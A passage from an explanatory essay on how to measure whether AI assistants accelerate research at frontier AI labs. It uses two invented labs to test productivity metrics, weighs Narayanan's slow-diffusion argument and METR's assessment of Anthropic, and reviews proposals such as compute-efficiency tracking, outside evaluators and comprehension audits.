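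| Pull requests | Rise about fourfold, because researchers test more ideas | Rise about eightfold, because a useless change counts as much as a useful one |
| Task trial | Shows a gain, but too small a one, because researchers withhold the tasks that AI helps with most | Shows a gain, because AI speeds up single tasks and the trial ignores how people use the saved time |
| Usage share | Rises from 10% to 90%, because it counts only who uses the tools | Rises from 10% to 90%, because adoption is the same |
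| Pretraining loss | Falls somewhat faster after several months, because researchers find better training methods sooner | Keeps to its old trend, because nobody finds better methods any sooner |

Pretraining loss is the only measure in the table that ranks the labs correctly. A manager who relied on authoring time or pull requests would wrongly conclude that Lab B had gained more.

The result of the task trial depends on why Lab B's research hasn't improved. If the assistants only make programs longer, tasks will take as long as before, and the trial will correctly show no gain. If the assistants save time that people then waste, the trial will show a real gain on each task, which is easy to mistake for a gain in research.

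A survey can also miss Lab A's gain if its threshold is too high. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which Anthropic asked staff whether Claude Opus 4.5 could completely automate a junior researcher. Staff at both invented labs could truthfully answer no. METR raised a similar objection to Anthropic's February risk report, which it thought overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a no.

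Lab B is an extreme case. Kwa thinks at least one of padding, barely useful code and coding for fun would need a very large effect to bring researcher uplift at Anthropic below 2, let alone to nothing. Real labs probably fall between A and B, which makes them even harder to tell apart.

### Why most research code never reaches production

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. In this work, code is mostly a means of getting an answer. Suppose a researcher in Lab A tests 40 ideas for improving training in a year and writes 200 lines of code for each. Two work, so she adds 400 lines to the lab's training code and abandons the other 7,600. The abandoned code was still useful because it showed that 38 ideas aren't worth pursuing. With an AI assistant, she tests 80 ideas, and four work.

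Even the code she keeps reaches users only when the lab trains and releases a new model. If Lab A still releases a model every four months, as it did before it had assistants, its deployment frequency hasn't changed. The lead time for her training code is still several months, because training takes as long as before. Each release now contains twice as many of her improvements, but none of the DORA metrics measures how good a release is.

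Labs also run a lot of ordinary software, such as chat apps and billing systems, and the DORA metrics work as well there as anywhere else. But the teams responsible for it could triple their deployments in a year when research made no progress. If a lab publishes one set of metrics for the whole company, faster product teams could make its research appear to have sped up.

### When everyone adopts

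By the end of the year, only 50 of Lab A's 500 researchers don't use an assistant every day. These 50 are a poor comparison group because they probably do different work, such as managing people or developing theory. They also benefit from AI indirectly, for example when they run experiments with a tool that a colleague built using an assistant. Since output doubles for everyone in Lab A, including these 50, comparing users with non-users would show no effect.

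Shared chips can cause the opposite error and make the gain look too large, even in a randomised trial. Suppose another lab has 100 researchers and enough chips for 1,000 experiments a month, so each researcher runs ten. The lab gives assistants to a random half. Those 50 people now prepare experiments faster and run 15 each, leaving enough chips for the others to run only five each. In the trial, assistants appear to triple the number of experiments a researcher runs, but the lab's total is still 1,000 a month.

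The lab could avoid much of this by randomising whole teams and giving each team a fixed share of the chips. But 500 researchers in teams of ten make only 50 teams, and some would have to work without AI for months. METR (2026) had trouble finding open-source developers willing to work without AI for even half their tasks. A lab would find it easier to give some teams last year's assistant and others the newest one, but this would measure only the difference between the two assistants.

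### Better researchers or more chips

Even if a lab can reliably measure how quickly its models improve, it still has to work out why they improved. Greenblatt's formula gives the following speeds for the two labs.

| | Researcher output | Computing power | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 2 times | Unchanged | 2^0.55 = 1.46 times |
| Lab B, if it triples its chips | Unchanged | 3 times | 3^0.45 = 1.64 times |
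| Lab A, if it triples its chips | 2 times | 3 times | 1.46 × 1.64 = 2.40 times |

With three times the chips, Lab B would speed up more than Lab A, even though Lab B's assistants contribute nothing. It would need only 2.3 times as many chips to match Lab A. Kwa estimates that AI computing power grows threefold a year, so a difference of this size could easily arise.

A lab that has tripled its computing power every year may have needed that growth just to keep up its usual pace, because improvements get harder to find. If its progress accelerates, the cause could be faster growth in computing power than usual rather than AI adoption. To check this, outsiders need several years of records showing how much computing power went to experiments and how much to the final training of models.

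The effect on pretraining loss would be smaller still. Suppose that both labs' training compute triples every year, and that better methods normally cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together, these raise effective compute ninefold a year. If Lab A finds better methods 1.46 times as fast, they contribute a factor of 3^1.46, or about five, and effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. Loss falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, so it would fall only about 1.23 times as fast. Lab B could produce the same curve by growing its training compute fivefold a year instead of threefold.

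Lab A's first year would show even less, because its researchers improve gradually. If their output rises steadily from its old level to double that, research averages 1.24 times its old speed over the year, and loss falls about 1.12 times as fast. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.06 a year on average from GPT-3.5 onwards. At that rate, Lab A's extra progress would be 0.007, which a new tokenizer could easily hide.

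Lab A would also stay below Anthropic's threshold, since its overall progress hasn't doubled. Kwa thinks AI alone could double overall progress only if it automated more than 90% of coding, so a lab below the threshold may already have changed a great deal.

### The case for slow effects

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but over decades. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote talk published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan describes four stages: models improve, companies build products with them, people start using the products, and organisations rearrange their work to take advantage of them.

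Narayanan thinks the last stage is the slowest. Factory owners who replaced their steam engines with electric generators benefited only after they had reorganised their factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained people, which took about 40 years. In his view, software companies have barely started on the equivalent changes, even though their developers adopted coding agents quickly.

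Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the developer can answer for. AI speeds up only the writing, which was perhaps a third of the work to begin with. By the bottleneck calculation, that limits the gain on the same work to a factor of 1.5. He also expects the other two parts to grow, because someone has to specify and check all the extra code.

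His team's tests suggest another source of delay. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. People can use an agent that always fails at the same 30% of tasks by giving it the other 70%, but if it fails unpredictably 30% of the time, they have to check everything.

Flat delivery metrics fit this account well, because a team limited by deciding and checking can write much more code without delivering more, as in Lab B. Narayanan also told O'Reilly that he and Kapoor don't expect self-improving AI to be an exception to slow diffusion. As evidence of the lag, he pointed out that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users had been using its reasoning models on a given day.

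That evidence is less relevant to the two invented labs, where 90% of researchers already use the tools. A real lab also faces fewer obstacles than a hospital or a bank because it builds the assistants itself, its staff understand how the assistants work, and it seldom needs a regulator's permission to change how it runs experiments. The argument is therefore much stronger for the economy than for a lab's own research.

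Narayanan accepts that AI could soon make models much faster and more efficient, because a computer can test those qualities automatically. He is more doubtful about creativity, which nobody knows how to test well. If a lab's AI tried thousands of small changes and kept those that worked, the lab could say that AI had built its own successor, but he would call that "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning automatic tuning of a model's settings. AI models have solved open mathematical problems, which weakens his point about creativity somewhat, though a proof is much easier to check than a research plan.

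Other experts are divided too. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop about automated AI research, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) write that some people regard the AI tools labs use as a step towards full automation, while others see them as a fairly mundane extension of earlier software tools. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes the first view in *Automating AI Research* (2026), where he says he reluctantly came to believe that AI will automate AI research from end to end.

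### Which measure would move?

People who expect a fast speedup can correctly reply that flat delivery metrics prove nothing, because those metrics don't cover research. Lab A's DORA metrics, for example, would be flat. Anthropic makes a related argument about public benchmarks, which measure what models can do but not how much they speed up the development of the next model. It concludes that people need evidence from inside the labs.

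But Lab B's DORA metrics would be flat too. Anyone who believes in a speedup that the usual metrics miss should predict, before looking at the data, which measure would show it and by roughly how much, because otherwise no result could count against the belief.

Compute efficiency is a good candidate measure. Chan and colleagues propose recording how much less computing power a lab needs each year to reach a given score. In the example above, the yearly gain would be about fivefold in Lab A and threefold in Lab B. Training a bigger model would directly lower pretraining loss, but it wouldn't directly raise this figure.

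The measure still has two weaknesses. First, some methods help more in larger training runs. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times the computing power. A lab that moved to larger runs could therefore seem to have found better methods when it was only getting more out of old ones. Second, more chips for experiments would help researchers find methods faster, with or without AI.

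Lab A's managers could deal with both problems by making a more specific prediction. They could say that if the computing power for experiments grows at its usual rate, efficiency at a fixed training size will improve fivefold over the next year instead of threefold. A gain of only threefold would then mean that either researchers' output had not doubled or the extra output had gone into work the chosen score doesn't cover.

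In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looks for signs that outsiders can observe, including benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue and the price of computing power. If algorithms improve quickly while the supply of chips grows slowly, each chip becomes more valuable and its price should rise. The prediction is sensible, but the price would also rise if more customers wanted to use existing models. Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

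METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest to meeting the challenge because it names a measure, the company's version of Epoch's index, and reports that the index rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny, the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, and METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

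Narayanan could accept even the higher figure, because it covers well-specified tasks, where he expects AI to help. The two views differ more about the near future. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. If Narayanan's frictions also apply inside a lab, the acceleration should level off as researchers spend a growing share of their time deciding what to try and checking the results.

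Narayanan has also proposed a test that could count against his view. His team gives AI agents a few thousand dollars and an open-ended research problem that human researchers have worked on but not yet published on. Those researchers then judge the agents' work. If the agents often matched the human papers, it would be much harder to argue that AI research needs a kind of creativity that AI lacks.

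### Proposals for tracking automated AI research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and recommend using several together, because none is reliable alone. Most of these metrics would not distinguish between the two invented labs.

| Proposal | What the lab would record | What it would show in Labs A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Time records | Hours spent on coding, designing experiments, directing AI and checking its work | More time directing and checking AI in both |
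| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers | No change in either |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | A rise in both, if they pay for more AI use |
| Compute allocation | Computing power used for experiments, training and running assistants | More used by assistants in both, but also whether extra chips could explain faster progress |
| Reviews of past work | Share of AI-written code and analyses that contain faults | Possibly more faults in B, but perfectly correct code can also be useless |
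| Compute efficiency | Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | A faster improvement in A only |

Software would create the time records by classifying what is on each researcher's screen, probably with the help of AI. It would miss thinking people do away from their computers, and some staff would object to being watched. The records would still be valuable alongside code counts, because Kwa's estimates depend heavily on how much time researchers spend coding.

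Capital share is easy to calculate, but it can rise even if AI has automated nothing. A lab that spends $1 billion on researchers and $4 billion on computing has a capital share of 80%, and tripling its computing budget would raise that to 92%. Headcount can mislead in the other direction. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers may become more valuable as AI helps them, so a lab could hire more people until AI can do the whole job.

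#### Removing people or assistants

A more direct test would remove some researchers, or their assistants, and measure how much progress slows. None of the 14 metrics does this. By Greenblatt's formula, Lab A could lose half its researchers and keep roughly its original pace, because those who remained would each do twice as much. If Lab B lost half its researchers, it would slow to about 68% (0.5^0.55) of its original pace. Removing the assistants would slow Lab A from 1.46 times its original pace back to that original pace, and would not affect Lab B.

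The lab would have to continue the test for months, because a researcher who loses her assistant for an afternoon can hold her meetings then and catch up on coding later. Few labs would accept such a delay while competing with others. Researchers who are used to assistants may also work more slowly without them than they did before they had them, which would exaggerate the benefit. It is easier to ask researchers how much of their team they would give up to keep the newest AI, as OpenAI did in a survey, but their answers are guesses.

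#### Letting outsiders in

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. The amount of research done by AI would rise in both invented labs. The allocation of computing power would be more useful for explaining an acceleration, particularly if Anthropic separated experiments from final training runs. Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its own risk assessors'.

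METR's assessment shows what such access can achieve. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time staff and that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens. METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know that most of the best evidence is missing.

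Access to that evidence didn't settle the question, however. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about what it meant. Although outside evaluators can catch a lab that misreports its data, they can't reconstruct a comparison group if there never was one.

Chan and colleagues suggest that labs report the more sensitive metrics confidentially to governments, possibly as averages for the whole industry. Averages would protect trade secrets, but they could also hide the lab that matters most. If research at one lab became 2.4 times as fast while four others stayed the same, the average speedup would be only 1.28 times.

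Governments and labs would also have to decide what to do with the numbers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has published measures of automation without saying what level would trigger limits. Anthropic's existing threshold concerns the overall pace of progress, so AI could come to lead most of the company's research without crossing it. The paper proposes that labs commit in advance to continuing only if the people responsible can show that they understand what they are building. Such an audit wouldn't measure speed, and either invented lab could fail it, because researchers at both now produce far more code than they used to read.
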